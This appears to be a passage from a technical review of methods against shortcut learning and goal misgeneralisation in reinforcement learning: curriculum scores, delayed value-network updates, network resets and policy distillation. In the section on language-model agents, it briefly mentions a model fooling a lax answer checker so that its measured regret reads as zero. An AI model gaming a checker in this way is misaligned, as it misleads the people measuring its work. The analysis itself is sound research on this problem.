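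They proposed scoring a level by

*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the agent's success rate on it. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and draws half of each training batch from them. On the robot task, it made little difference to average success but did better than other practical methods on the levels each agent found hardest. Exact regret, restricted to solvable levels, worked about as well, which suggests that the weakness lies in the estimates and not in regret itself.

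A score that works well for building general skill may still work poorly for finding shortcuts. Each hypothetical level below gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Level | Exact regret | Highest past reward minus recent average | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shortcut always fails, but the agent succeeded once by luck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
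| Shortcut always fails, and the agent has never succeeded | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only exact regret gives a high score to both levels where the shortcut fails. The original score of Jiang and colleagues would probably miss them too, once the value network learned to predict the failures. In practice, agents often act partly at random and may occasionally reach the goal by chance, which would raise *p* above zero. They also need some successes to learn from, so a level with a regret of 1 may be useless for training if the agent never solves it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that researchers had not yet studied learnability scores as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

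### When the highest-regret levels have nothing left to teach

Even exact regret can misdirect training if the agent lacks information it needs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels, the agent can see which lever is correct, and earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the other levels, the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large.

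When the answer is hidden, the agent can only guess, which earns about −9.7 on average. A policy that had the answer would earn 10, so the agent's regret is about 19.7, and training can't lower it. When the answer is visible, the regret can't exceed 2, even if the agent always picks a wrong lever. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing levels with a hidden answer.

In the experiment, a regret-based version of prioritised level replay trained the agent almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden, and the agent failed on levels where the answer was visible. The agent still met the minimax standard because its worst-case regret was as low as possible.

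Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains the agent in stages. It starts with the highest-regret levels for a set time, then moves to levels that the agent can tell apart from those, without changing the agent's behaviour in the earlier situations. With ReMiDi, agents solved every level with a visible answer and did as well as before on the others. The method requires knowing which situations each group of levels can lead to, which may be impractical in a large environment.

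The same problem weakens the guarantee against shortcuts. When some information is hidden, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* can promise only that the agent's reward in deployment will be within

ε + *g*

of the best possible, where *g* is the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. Suppose some levels have an unavoidable regret of 1, while levels in deployment have none. An agent could then keep a shortcut that costs it a full point in deployment without breaking the guarantee.

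How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce unavoidable regret, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual regret estimates are inaccurate, so better estimates could make the problem more common.

### Situations the generator cannot produce

A curriculum can make rare levels common, but only if its generator sometimes produces them. In the minimax regret experiments, when the generator produced no levels that distinguished the intended goal from the shortcut, agents trained with the main methods pursued the wrong goal.

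The researchers then gave ACCEL different edits, including one that moved the cheese to a random position or changed whether keys or chests were scarce. ACCEL now found distinguishing levels even when the original generator produced none, and its agents learned the intended goal. This worked because someone had made these features editable. For CoinRun, someone would likewise have to let the adversary control the coin's position.

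A person who thinks of moving the coin can place it at random in some levels without an adversary. An adversary is more useful when the person doesn't know which features the agent relies on, because they can let hundreds of features vary and high-regret levels can then show which one matters. The search therefore also tests for shortcuts that nobody suspected. It still can't vary a feature that the simulator treats as fixed, such as the look of a camera image if the simulator has only one style of lighting.

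Limited variation in the cheese's position sometimes helps. In another version of the corner game, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, and the researchers tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly for every region size they tried. The regret-based methods selected the few useful levels and in some cases produced agents that found the cheese throughout the maze.

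### Does starting with easy levels make shortcuts worse?

Many curricula move from easy levels to hard ones, either by design or because the scoring rule leads to it. Jiang and colleagues found that their method gradually shifted towards harder levels in two grid-based maze games, without any information about difficulty. In one of the games, agents with access to 6,000 training levels outperformed agents that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion. PAIRED also tends to start with easier mazes. If agents earn more for finishing quickly, the second agent scores highest on easy mazes, so the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the first agent still fails.

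Starting with easy levels could plausibly entrench a shortcut if the shortcut works on all of them. Suppose a mouse trains first on mazes with the cheese in the corner and later on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. It would get full reward for going to the corner throughout the first stage and might be slow to change afterwards.

But saving the distinguishing levels for later also makes them more concentrated. If they are 1% of all levels and appear only in the last tenth of training, they make up 10% of that stage, about the share that domain randomisation needed in the corner game when the mix stayed constant. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Dennis and colleagues tested whether 10% would still be enough after a long first stage. They also didn't compare an easy-first order with the reverse, or check which cues the agents used.

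The long runs in the dish game provide some indirect evidence. Agents that were still pursuing the dish after 200 million steps later gave it up when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, so an early shortcut is not necessarily permanent. In the Frozen T-Maze, however, agents learned to use the signal and then stopped using it, although the levels stayed the same, so good early behavior can also be lost. A later section discusses whether a network itself becomes harder to change after early training.

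A level's difficulty also doesn't determine whether it separates the cue from the goal. For example, a maze with the cheese two steps from the mouse and far from the corner is easy but still separates them. A regret-based curriculum could choose such a maze early, because an agent that heads for the corner misses reward it could easily have earned. If a curriculum instead orders mazes by the distance between the mouse and the cheese, its early mazes would separate the cheese from the corner only by chance.

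### Curricula for language-model agents

Researchers could use the same scoring rules to choose training questions for a language model. Sampling For Learnability needs tasks with a clear success or failure, such as questions with checkable answers. But a curriculum based only on whether answers are correct can miss shortcuts in how the model reached them.

The web search experiments of Yang and colleagues show how large this blind spot could be. If a perfect policy would answer every school maths question correctly, average regret is 1 minus the accuracy. Regret was 0.170 with the web index tag and 0.156 without it. A regret-based curriculum would therefore give questions with the tag little extra priority, although the model searched needlessly on about 40% of them. With the answer-format instruction, regret was 0.184, compared with 0.066 without it, so a curriculum would be much more likely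 to select those questions.

Changing the reward would also help the curriculum detect the first shortcut. If each needless search lowered the reward by 0.5 points, as in Yang and colleagues' remedy, searching needlessly on 40% of the questions would add at least 0.2 to the regret on questions with the tag.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the answer-format shortcut disappeared once enough of the questions with the cue were maths questions, so a curriculum might weaken the shortcut by raising that share. However, each mix stayed fixed throughout training, so the experiments did not test which order works best or whether an automatic rule would have found the right questions.

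An automatic rule would also depend on the answer checker. If a model fooled the lax checker of Helff and colleagues, its measured regret on those puzzles would be zero, so a regret-based curriculum would treat them as mastered.

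## Does updating parts of the network less often help?

A curriculum changes which levels an agent trains on. Researchers can also keep the levels the same and change how often they update each part of the network. Most work on this approach concerns the value network, which predicts future reward and seems to memorise training levels more readily than the policy does.

### Why the value network memorises

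*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and earns reward for correctly accepting or rejecting each one. The right decision depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the reward still to come depends on how many parts are left, which varies from level to level. If each correct decision earns 1 point, a perfect agent should predict 3 points with three parts left and 10 points with ten left, but it should reject a defective part in both cases.

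The value network therefore needs some information about the level that the policy doesn't. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this harms the policy when the two share layers, as they usually do in agents that learn from images. The shared layers turn the image into features, and two small output layers turn those features into actions and a reward prediction. If the shared layers learn to recognise individual levels, the policy can use that information too. On the assembly line, the policy might learn that three parts mean level 1, where the triangle is the one to reject.

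Measurements support this account. When Garcin and colleagues gave PPO separate policy and value networks, the policy network's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features had, while the value network's features carried 35% more.

The problem is worse when there are few samples per level. A run of 25 million steps on 200 levels gives the value network an average of 125,000 steps per level. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, adds that prediction targets have little structure early in training, which makes agents prone to memorisation. Lyle's remedy is distillation, which the next section covers.

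### Measuring stiffness

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for memorisation by asking whether learning about one state helps the value network with another. They used a measure called stiffness. For two states *s* and *s*′, it is

ρ(*s*, *s*′) = ∇*J*(*s*) · ∇*J*(*s*′) / (‖∇*J*(*s*)‖ ‖∇*J*(*s*′)‖),

where *J*(*s*) is the squared error of the reward prediction in state *s*, and ∇*J*(*s*) is its gradient, which gives the direction in which the network's weights would change the error fastest. Stiffness is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Near 1, a small update that improves one prediction also improves the other. At 0 it has almost no effect on the other, and below 0 it makes the other worse. For a network with only two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give a stiffness of 0.96, while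 (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0.

Moon and colleagues trained agents on between 1 and 200 levels of each Procgen game for 8 million steps, and averaged stiffness over all pairs of states in batches of 16,384. In most games, stiffness fell as the number of levels rose. They conclude that a value network trained on more levels relies more on memorising individual states. This is reasonable, but some of the fall might occur even without more memorisation, because states from 200 levels differ more than states from one level.

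High stiffness doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The CoinRun value network that Langosco and colleagues studied predicted high reward near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. That rule works in every training level, so updates from different levels could agree closely and still reinforce the wrong cue.

Moon and colleagues first tried two ways to restrain the value network directly. One made it discount distant rewards more heavily, and the other penalised large predictions. Each raised scores on both training and unseen levels by about 10 percentage points relative to PPO's score. But the predictions levelled off too early and stayed inaccurate to the end of training, so they looked for a restraint that would weaken over time.

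### Three schedules

PPO, as usually used on Procgen, trains the policy and the value network together on every batch. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) split their training into separate phases. Moon and colleagues then changed what happens to the value network between those phases and called the result Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient ("critic" is another name for the value network).

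The table uses the settings from the 2022 comparison, in which each batch contains 16,384 steps of fresh experience.

| | PPO | Phasic Policy Gradient | Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Shared layers, with policy and value outputs | Separate policy and value networks; the policy network has a spare value output | Shared layers, with policy and value outputs |
| After each batch | Train policy and value, 3 passes | Train policy and value network, 1 pass | Train policy, 1 pass; hold value predictions steady |
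| After every 32 batches | Nothing extra | Train value network and spare output on all 32 batches, 6 passes; hold policy steady | Train value output on all 32 batches, 6 passes; hold policy steady |

Phasic Policy Gradient runs an auxiliary phase after every 32 batches. This phase trains the spare value output, which is not used to judge actions. The training also changes the layers beneath that output, which gives the policy features useful for predicting reward. A penalty discourages any change in the policy's action probabilities during this phase.

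The delayed method also needs a penalty during the policy phases, because training the policy changes the shared layers and would otherwise disturb the value predictions. The penalty is the average over the batch of

½ (*V*(*s*) − *V*_old(*s*))²,

where *V*_old is the prediction from just before the update. The value output therefore stays roughly where it was until the next auxiliary phase.

The delayed method trains the value output less often than PPO does, but it makes four times as many updates in total. In a run of 25 million steps, PPO trains its value output after each of about 1,526 batches, while the delayed method does so only in about 47 auxiliary phases, one every 32 batches. Each phase contains 3,072 small updates, compared with the 768 that PPO makes over the same 32 batches. The delayed updates also use much more varied data.

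The effect of the delay also fades during training, as the researchers wanted. The policy improves before the value output catches up, so early predictions are too low. In most games, the predictions later reached the true values.

### Scores on unseen levels

Moon and colleagues compared the schedules on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and 10 runs per game. They divided each game's average score on unseen levels by PPO's score and averaged the results. Phasic Policy Gradient reached 160.3% and the delayed method 184.5%. Also training the network to learn how actions change the game raised the delayed method's result to 202.2%.

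The table shows average scores for seven of the games, with training levels first and unseen levels second.

| Game | PPO | Phasic | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 11.0 → 3.4 | 24.1 → 16.4 | 32.8 → 23.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.5 → 1.9 | 7.9 → 3.6 | 11.9 → 6.7 |
| Plunder | 6.2 → 5.0 | 14.5 → 13.7 | 15.7 → 13.7 |
| CaveFlyer | 7.1 → 5.2 | 10.0 → 7.7 | 9.0 → 6.3 |
| Ninja | 7.8 → 5.7 | 9.8 → 6.7 | 9.6 → 6.3 |
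| Miner | 12.8 → 9.2 | 11.6 → 7.6 | 12.7 → 9.1 |
| CoinRun | 9.6 → 8.8 | 10.0 → 8.9 | 9.9 → 8.5 |

On unseen levels, the delayed method beat the phasic one in nine games, tied in Plunder and did worse in six. It scored slightly below PPO in CoinRun and Miner, but both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

BigFish and Dodgeball account for nearly all of the delayed method's lead over the phasic one. Each game's score is divided by PPO's, which was only 3.4 in BigFish and 1.9 in Dodgeball, so an extra point in either game raises the average far more than an extra point in FruitBot, where PPO scored 27.5. Without those two games, the averages are about 135% for the phasic method and 137% for the delayed one. Moon and colleagues also report statistically significant improvements with other ways of averaging, so the lead is probably not just an artefact of dividing by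 PPO's score. Still, the 24-point average lead on Procgen is a poor guide to how the delay would affect performance in a new game.

Both methods also raised scores on the training levels, to 136.7% and 148.9% of PPO's. Part of the improvement on unseen levels may therefore come from learning the games better in general. In CoinRun, the generalisation gap was wider with the delayed method (1.4 points) than with PPO (0.8 points).

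### No test of a particular cue

All these scores measure reward on unseen levels, where CoinRun's coin is still at the end, so they don't show whether an agent relies on a specific cue, such as the coin's position. A direct test would be to train several agents under each schedule and then test them with the coin moved.

The result of that test is hard to predict, because a delayed value network might memorise fewer levels but still associate the end wall with reward.

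Delaying value updates might even strengthen some habits. In Suau's account of the key and the door, an accurate value prediction means that routine successes affect the policy little and rare failures affect it a lot. Suppose the agent has the key 99% of the time when it reaches the door, so its true average reward there is 0.99. A success then has an advantage of only 0.01. If a delayed value output still predicts 0.80, the advantage is 0.20, and the frequent successes influence the policy much more. This is only a possibility, since normalising the advantages would change these numbers, but it means that a schedule that helps on unseen levels may not also weaken shortcuts.

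### Better features or better value estimates?

Delaying the value output may help by giving the policy better features through the shared layers, or by giving training better estimates of which actions were good. To separate these effects, Moon and colleagues added a second value network to the delayed method. This network trained without delay, as in Phasic Policy Gradient, and supplied all the estimates, so the delayed output served only to shape the policy's features.

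This version scored 174.4% on unseen levels, compared with 160.3% for the phasic method and 184.5% for the full delayed method. Better features therefore seem to explain about 14 points of the 24-point gap between those two methods, and using the delayed estimates themselves may explain the other 10. Each score is uncertain by around 5 or 6 points, so the split is rough.

The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of delay. The spare value output in Phasic Policy Gradient already trains only in the auxiliary phase. The main differences in the version with two value networks are that the delayed output stays steady during the policy phases and generates its own training targets, so the 14 points could come from either change.

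### Is the delay what matters?

Cobbe and colleagues found that Phasic Policy Gradient did worse when auxiliary phases came too often. They varied the interval from 2 to 32 batches and suspected that each auxiliary phase interfered with the policy. But a shorter interval also leaves less stored data to train on, so the experiment changed the variety of the data along with the frequency of the phases. Each batch contained 65,536 steps, so the store held 131,072 steps with an interval of 2 batches and about 2.1 million with an interval of 32.

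*PPG Reloaded* (2023) tests these explanations separately on all 16 games, measuring both learning speed and generalisation. Frequent auxiliary training performed just as well as infrequent training, as long as the data remained diverse and the penalty on changing the policy was equally strong. Making many passes over the data was also unnecessary. These results are strong evidence that infrequent updating does not cause the phasic method's gains, though the paper doesn't directly test the delayed value output that Moon and colleagues added.

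In 2025, Garcin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the data. They varied how much stored experience each auxiliary update used, and scores rose only when the batches were large and diverse. Extra updates mainly caused the policy's features to encode more information about individual levels.

They also estimated how much of the available information about a level's identity the policy's features retained. With shared layers, the figure was 65% for PPO, 70% for the phasic method and 78% for the delayed one. With separate networks, it was 52%, 76% and 76%. The two methods that usually score better on unseen levels therefore retain more information about the training levels, which complicates the idea that these schedules work by preventing memorisation.

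This is compatible with a theoretical limit that Garcin and colleagues derive from earlier work:

generalisation gap ≤ √(2*D*² *I* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training levels, *I* is the information that the policy's features carry about which level the agent is in, and *D* is twice the largest possible size of the expected future reward. More information about the level allows a larger gap but doesn't force one. The policy may ignore that information, or the same features may include more that is useful on every level. Garcin and colleagues favour the second explanation.

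The delay also did not make the value network's own features less specific to the training levels. With separate networks, those features retained 82% of the information about the level under both the phasic and the delayed method, compared with 88% under PPO. Moon and colleagues had found higher stiffness with the delay in 12 of 16 games, at every number of levels. The two measures differ, since a network can recognise a level without its updates from that level conflicting with its updates from others.

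The size of the delayed method's advantage is also uncertain. Garcin and colleagues rewrote both algorithms in a different software library, using the recommended settings. On unseen levels, their phasic agents scored about 10% higher than the original implementation, and their delayed agents scored about 10% lower than Moon and colleagues reported. Applying those changes to the 2022 averages would give roughly 176% for the phasic method and 166% for the delayed one, reversing their order. This calculation is crude because the baselines may not match, but it shows that small software differences can matter as much as the schedule. Garcin and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the libraries and did not investigate further.

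They also found that a separate value network influences which data the agent collects. Its estimates affect the policy, which tends to visit states with more information about future reward. This bias generally lowered scores. Changing how the value network is trained can therefore change the data the agent collects and the correlations it learns from.

### How many times to reuse a batch

Sample reuse is the number of training passes over each batch of experience. Cobbe and colleagues tried one to six passes in PPO, and three worked best. In Phasic Policy Gradient, where they could set reuse for the policy separately, a single pass for the policy was almost always best or close to it. They inferred that extra passes help PPO by giving its value network more training.

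Extra passes in the auxiliary phase also helped, up to about six. These experiments measured how quickly agents earned reward as they gained experience, so they don't show the best setting for unseen levels.

If the source of the data matters, the finding can be reconciled with Moon and colleagues' argument that the value network memorises too much. Six passes over 32 batches of varied experience give the network less opportunity to memorise than many passes over the latest batch alone.

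Too little value training can also undermine a curriculum. *Syllabus* (2024) combined Phasic Policy Gradient with prioritised level replay, which chooses levels by the value network's errors, on 10 Procgen games. Level replay did worse than choosing levels at random when the value network had one training pass after each batch, and only matched random choice with three. According to the paper, this is probably because inaccurate value predictions produce misleading level scores. Combining such a curriculum with a delayed value output could cause the same problem.

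### Updates per environment step

The update-to-data ratio is the number of weight updates for each new step of experience. It differs from sample reuse because it also depends on batch size. With the settings above, PPO updates its value output about 1.5 times per 1,000 steps, and the delayed method about 5.9 times. Both numbers are averages, so they don't show the long pauses in the delayed schedule.

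An off-policy agent can raise the ratio by sampling more often from its replay buffer, without collecting new data. It then learns more from each step, but its network also fits more closely to the particular data in the buffer. The phasic experiments are only indirect evidence about this ratio, because adding auxiliary passes raises both the ratio and sample reuse. The policy in those experiments also trains on fresh data, whereas an off-policy agent improves its policy using old data.

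### How often to refresh the targets

DQN has another delay. Part of the target for each of its reward predictions is its own prediction for the next state. If every update changed that target, the network would be chasing its own errors. DQN therefore computes targets with a frozen copy, called the target network, and refreshes the copy at intervals. In the simplest version, which stores its predictions in a table, the update is

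*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max_*a*′ *Q*⁻(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *Q* is the current prediction, *Q*⁻ is the frozen copy, *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, α is the step size and γ sets how much future reward counts. After *K* updates, *Q*⁻ becomes a copy of *Q*. Researchers call *K* the target update frequency, which is confusing, since a larger *K* means less frequent refreshing.

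Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, studied how to choose *K*. In a grid world and a simulated lunar landing task, training with short intervals sometimes failed completely. The agent learned quickly and then stalled with medium intervals, and learned slowly but succeeded with long ones. Early in training, even a rough target moves the predictions in the right direction. Close to the solution, errors in fitting the target matter more, so the agent benefits from more updates before each target refresh.

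They therefore recommend lengthening the interval during training. For the table version, they prove that this needs fewer samples than the best constant interval when the goal is high accuracy. Their rule multiplies *K* by γ^(−2/3) after each refresh, so with γ = 0.99 the interval grows by about 0.7% per refresh and doubles after roughly 103. In the two example tasks, growing intervals made learning more stable when the starting interval was short and did no harm when it was long.

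Neither the proof nor these experiments involve unseen levels. The improvement in *Q*'s accuracy applies to the training environment. If a cue predicts reward perfectly there, the agent can predict accurately by relying on that cue.

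## Does replacing or resetting the network during training help?

Delaying updates to the value network still leaves the same network in place throughout training. Early on, an agent has seen little of its environment and may learn crude cues that are barely adequate. If the network keeps building on those cues when better data arrive, a fresh network might do better. Researchers have tried replacing or resetting the network in several ways and mostly found higher scores.

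### Features that outlast the data they came from

A network's features are the aspects of the input that it has learned to respond to. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) suspected that a network reuses features from early training as long as they are useful enough, even when it could learn better ones. They call these older features "legacy features".

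Igl and colleagues tested the idea on an image classifier, because in reinforcement learning any change to training also changes the data that the agent collects. They trained the network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They altered the data for the first 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) and used the full, correct data for the last 1,500.

In one version, the network started with a small fraction of the images and received more after each epoch, much as an agent gradually sees more of its environment. The other two versions started with all the labels wrong and gradually corrected them. One kept each wrong label until it was corrected, and the other drew new wrong labels every epoch. The wrong labels imitate the errors that a half-trained value network introduces.

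| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final error, training images | Final error, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| New wrong labels each epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images at first | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks eventually fit the training images almost perfectly, but the one that started with few images made 58% more mistakes on test images than the one trained on unaltered data. Training it for 1,500 epochs on the full data didn't fix this.

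In a second experiment, Igl and colleagues tested which early features lower a network's final accuracy. They trained the network for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of correct examples, then for 800 epochs on the full data. To measure how useful the first-phase features were, they froze those features and retrained only the last layer on the full data. The final network did almost as well as one trained on good data throughout when this retraining gave an accuracy of about 30%, meaning the features were nearly useless, but its accuracy was markedly lower when the retraining gave around 60%.

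This counts against the idea that early training simply damages the network, for example by leaving units that no longer respond to anything. Such damage should have been at least as bad after the least useful training. The legacy explanation fits better, because training wouldn't favor reusing features that don't work.

The result also somewhat supports the worry that a curriculum of narrow, easy levels could leave lasting habits. But the researchers studied a classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent, and tested it on new photographs of the same kind. By this report's definitions, they measured overfitting and didn't check for a particular shortcut.

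### Iterated Relearning

The damaged networks had poor features, but their outputs on the training images were still good, so a new network could learn from them. Igl and colleagues trained fresh networks for 1,000 epochs to reproduce those outputs, without using the true labels. The new networks reached the same test accuracy as a network trained on unaltered data.

Iterated Relearning, or ITER, applies this to agents:

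1. Train the policy and value network with an ordinary algorithm, which was PPO in these experiments.
2. Create a "student" network with random weights.
3. Train the student to imitate the current network, the "teacher", on the data that the teacher collects.
4. Discard the teacher and let the student take over.
5. Repeat.

The student minimises

*L* = α_π *L*_π + α_V *L*_V + *L*_PG + λ *L*_TD.

The first term measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and the second is the squared difference between their reward predictions. The weights α_π and α_V shrink during each distillation phase. The last two terms are ordinary reinforcement learning losses, *L*_PG for the policy and *L*_TD for the reward predictions. Because the student never copies the teacher perfectly, its reward could drop when it takes over. These two terms reduce that drop, and scores fell without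 them.

In the main experiments, the teacher and student learned simultaneously from the same batches, so the method needed no extra experience. On Procgen, each of three processors trained for 250 million frames. The first distillation phase started after 50 million frames and each phase lasted 70 million, leaving time for two complete replacements. In a variant of Sokoban where the player can also pull boxes, distillation phases that were long enough at first became too short as the policy grew more complex, but phases twice as long slowed learning from the start.

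Igl and colleagues first tested ITER in Multiroom, where the agent has to cross one to four connected rooms and open the doors between them. Over 12 runs, agents trained with ITER earned more reward than agents trained with PPO alone, and the advantage was larger with more rooms. Training and testing used the same very large set of random layouts, so the agents weren't tested on a separate set of levels.

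In the Procgen experiments, agents trained on 500 levels of each of six games, and ITER raised the average score on unseen levels. It also helped when added to a method designed to limit overfitting. In Climber, only the scores on unseen levels rose, as one would expect if the student network had learned better features. In BigFish, the training scores rose as well, so some of the gain on unseen levels may come from playing the game better in general.

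CoinRun was not one of the six games. Igl and colleagues left out several games in which scores on unseen levels stopped improving after a brief initial jump, and suggested that these were either too hard or could be played reasonably well with a very simple policy. Running to the right in CoinRun is such a policy. The selection made sense for measuring generalisation, but it excluded the game in which a shortcut would have been easiest to test for.

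### Primacy bias

Off-policy agents can also start again with a reset network, because their replay buffer still holds the earlier experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied primacy bias, the tendency of agents to overfit to their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones.

Two experiments used a simulated four-legged robot. In the first, an agent using SAC collected 100 steps of experience, trained on them 100,000 times, and then continued training normally. It never recovered, even after almost a million new steps. In the second, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. The researchers gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance, so the original agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

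Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals and keep the buffer. The table gives the interquartile mean for each method at its best setting. On Atari, a score of 1 equals the human reference score.

| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Interval | Score without → with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 steps | 0.380 → 0.478 |
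| SAC, robot control from sensor readings | All | 200,000 steps | 501 → 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 steps | 569 → 762 |

Scores dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the replay buffer as well hurt performance badly. The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per environment step, and at 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's performance. On tasks where the ordinary agent already did well, such as making a simulated cheetah run, resets made no real difference.

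All these scores come from the tasks that the agents trained on, so they say little about unseen levels and nothing about shortcuts.

Resetting only the last layers may also leave in place the features a shortcut relies on. If an Atari agent's lower layers have learned to detect the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the ball, a new last layer has to work with those features. Igl and colleagues attribute the lasting harm to the features. Yet SPR scored best when only the last layer was reset, so the schedule that is best for reward may not be best for removing an agent's reliance on a cue.

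### Overfitting, or a lost ability to learn?

The benefit of resets has other possible explanations. One is that the network gradually loses its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn from new data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by giving the network a small extra task during training. They add random offsets to its current outputs and train it to produce the shifted values. Plasticity is then

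*P* = [*L*(θ) − *L*(θ′)] / *L*(θ),

where *L*(θ) is the error before this extra training and *L*(θ′) is the error after a fixed number of steps. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, *P* is 0.8. If the same number of steps later in training only reduces it from 0.5 to 0.4, *P* has dropped to 0.2.

Another explanation is that the reward predictions diverge, with errors building up until the predictions are far too large. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier work that attributes primacy bias to this early divergence instead of overfitting. Nikishin and colleagues also saw runs in which predictions diverged and recovered only after a reset.

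Bordne and Biedenkapp tested resets by adding random noise to what simulated robots observe or do. Noise should average out over a long run if early and late experiences count equally, but not if the network is stuck on its early experiences. In that case, resets should help more as noise increases. The relative advantage of resets did grow with the noise level when observations were noisy. With noisy actions, resets still helped, but their advantage didn't grow. Resets made no difference on the easiest of the three tasks, and in the most difficult noisy settings the main cause of failure was diverging predictions. The researchers say they didn't verify the mechanism directly.

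So the question remains open. *AltNet* (2025) treats primacy bias as one aspect of plasticity loss and states that the precise cause of that loss is unknown. The explanations also seem to concern different failures. Igl and colleagues' classifiers could still learn, fitting the full training data almost perfectly, but they generalised worse. Nikishin and colleagues' heavily trained agent couldn't improve on its own task. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) similarly notes that a network may keep updating and still fail to transfer what it learns.

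A network that can no longer learn might keep a shortcut even after a curriculum starts to supply levels where the shortcut fails, and a reset should help in that case. But if the network can still learn and the shortcut still earns full reward, restoring plasticity adds no incentive to drop the shortcut. The mouse agents that pursued the dish for 200 million steps and later stopped could clearly still learn.

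*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity matters less when the data change gradually. Igl and colleagues also changed their data gradually, over 1,000 epochs, but still found lasting harm to performance on test images. Both results may hold if gradual change preserves the network's ability to learn but does not guarantee that it learns good features.

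### Starting again too often

Constantly replacing the network can do more harm than good, because each new network needs time to catch up. Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, studied this with a real cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Their algorithm is a modern version of one from 2005, but it keeps the same network throughout instead of training a new one from scratch at every iteration.

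Learning was slower and less steady when training restarted from a fresh network after every episode. The best policy appeared after 413 episodes, compared with 74 to 108 in five runs that kept the network. Even after the agent learned to balance the pole, about half of the policies failed to keep it up reliably. The best policy was about as good as those from the normal method.

This was a single run. Because training from scratch takes so long, the agent recalculated its learning targets only once per episode instead of four times. Lange and colleagues suggest that recalculating less often may explain the slow learning, so we can't attribute all of it to the fresh networks.

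Another of their experiments suggests that using a fresh network isn't a problem if it has enough data and time. They trained three new networks on recordings of the first 134 episodes of one run, and these networks collected no data of their own. All three became about as good as the original. In all five normal runs, the policy got worse after about 200 episodes. A fresh network trained on all 500 episodes of one run, with a lower learning rate, produced slightly better policies than the original run's best. This resembles Nikishin and colleagues' result with the failing agent's buffer, although the lower learning rate may have contributed.

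### Distilling once, after training

An agent's policy can also be transferred to a new network just once, after training ends. Lyle and colleagues found that this "student" network sometimes does better on unseen levels than its teacher, and they thought this was partly because its training targets stay fixed. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) recommend training several students on as varied a set of situations from the training levels as possible, then averaging their outputs.

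Their mathematical argument considers changes that leave the best action the same, such as rotating the whole scene. For an average of *N* students, they prove that with high probability

*J** − *J*_student ≤ *K* (κ *C*₁ + *C*₂ / √*N*),

where the left side is the reward lost on test levels compared with the best policy, and κ measures how poorly the training situations cover the possible changes. *K*, *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the task, the network and the data. Going from 1 student to 100 cuts the second part to a tenth but leaves the first part as it was. The teacher has to be optimal on the training levels, though it can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. The proof also assumes infinitely wide networks, so the researchers checked the conclusions with ordinary ones.

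The experiment used a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target and can approach it from different angles. With four training angles, the average reward at new angles was 0.78 for one student, 0.86 for 10 and 0.98 for 100. Reward on the training angles stayed at 1.17. Adding training angles had a larger effect. A single student scored 0.39 with two angles, 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight.

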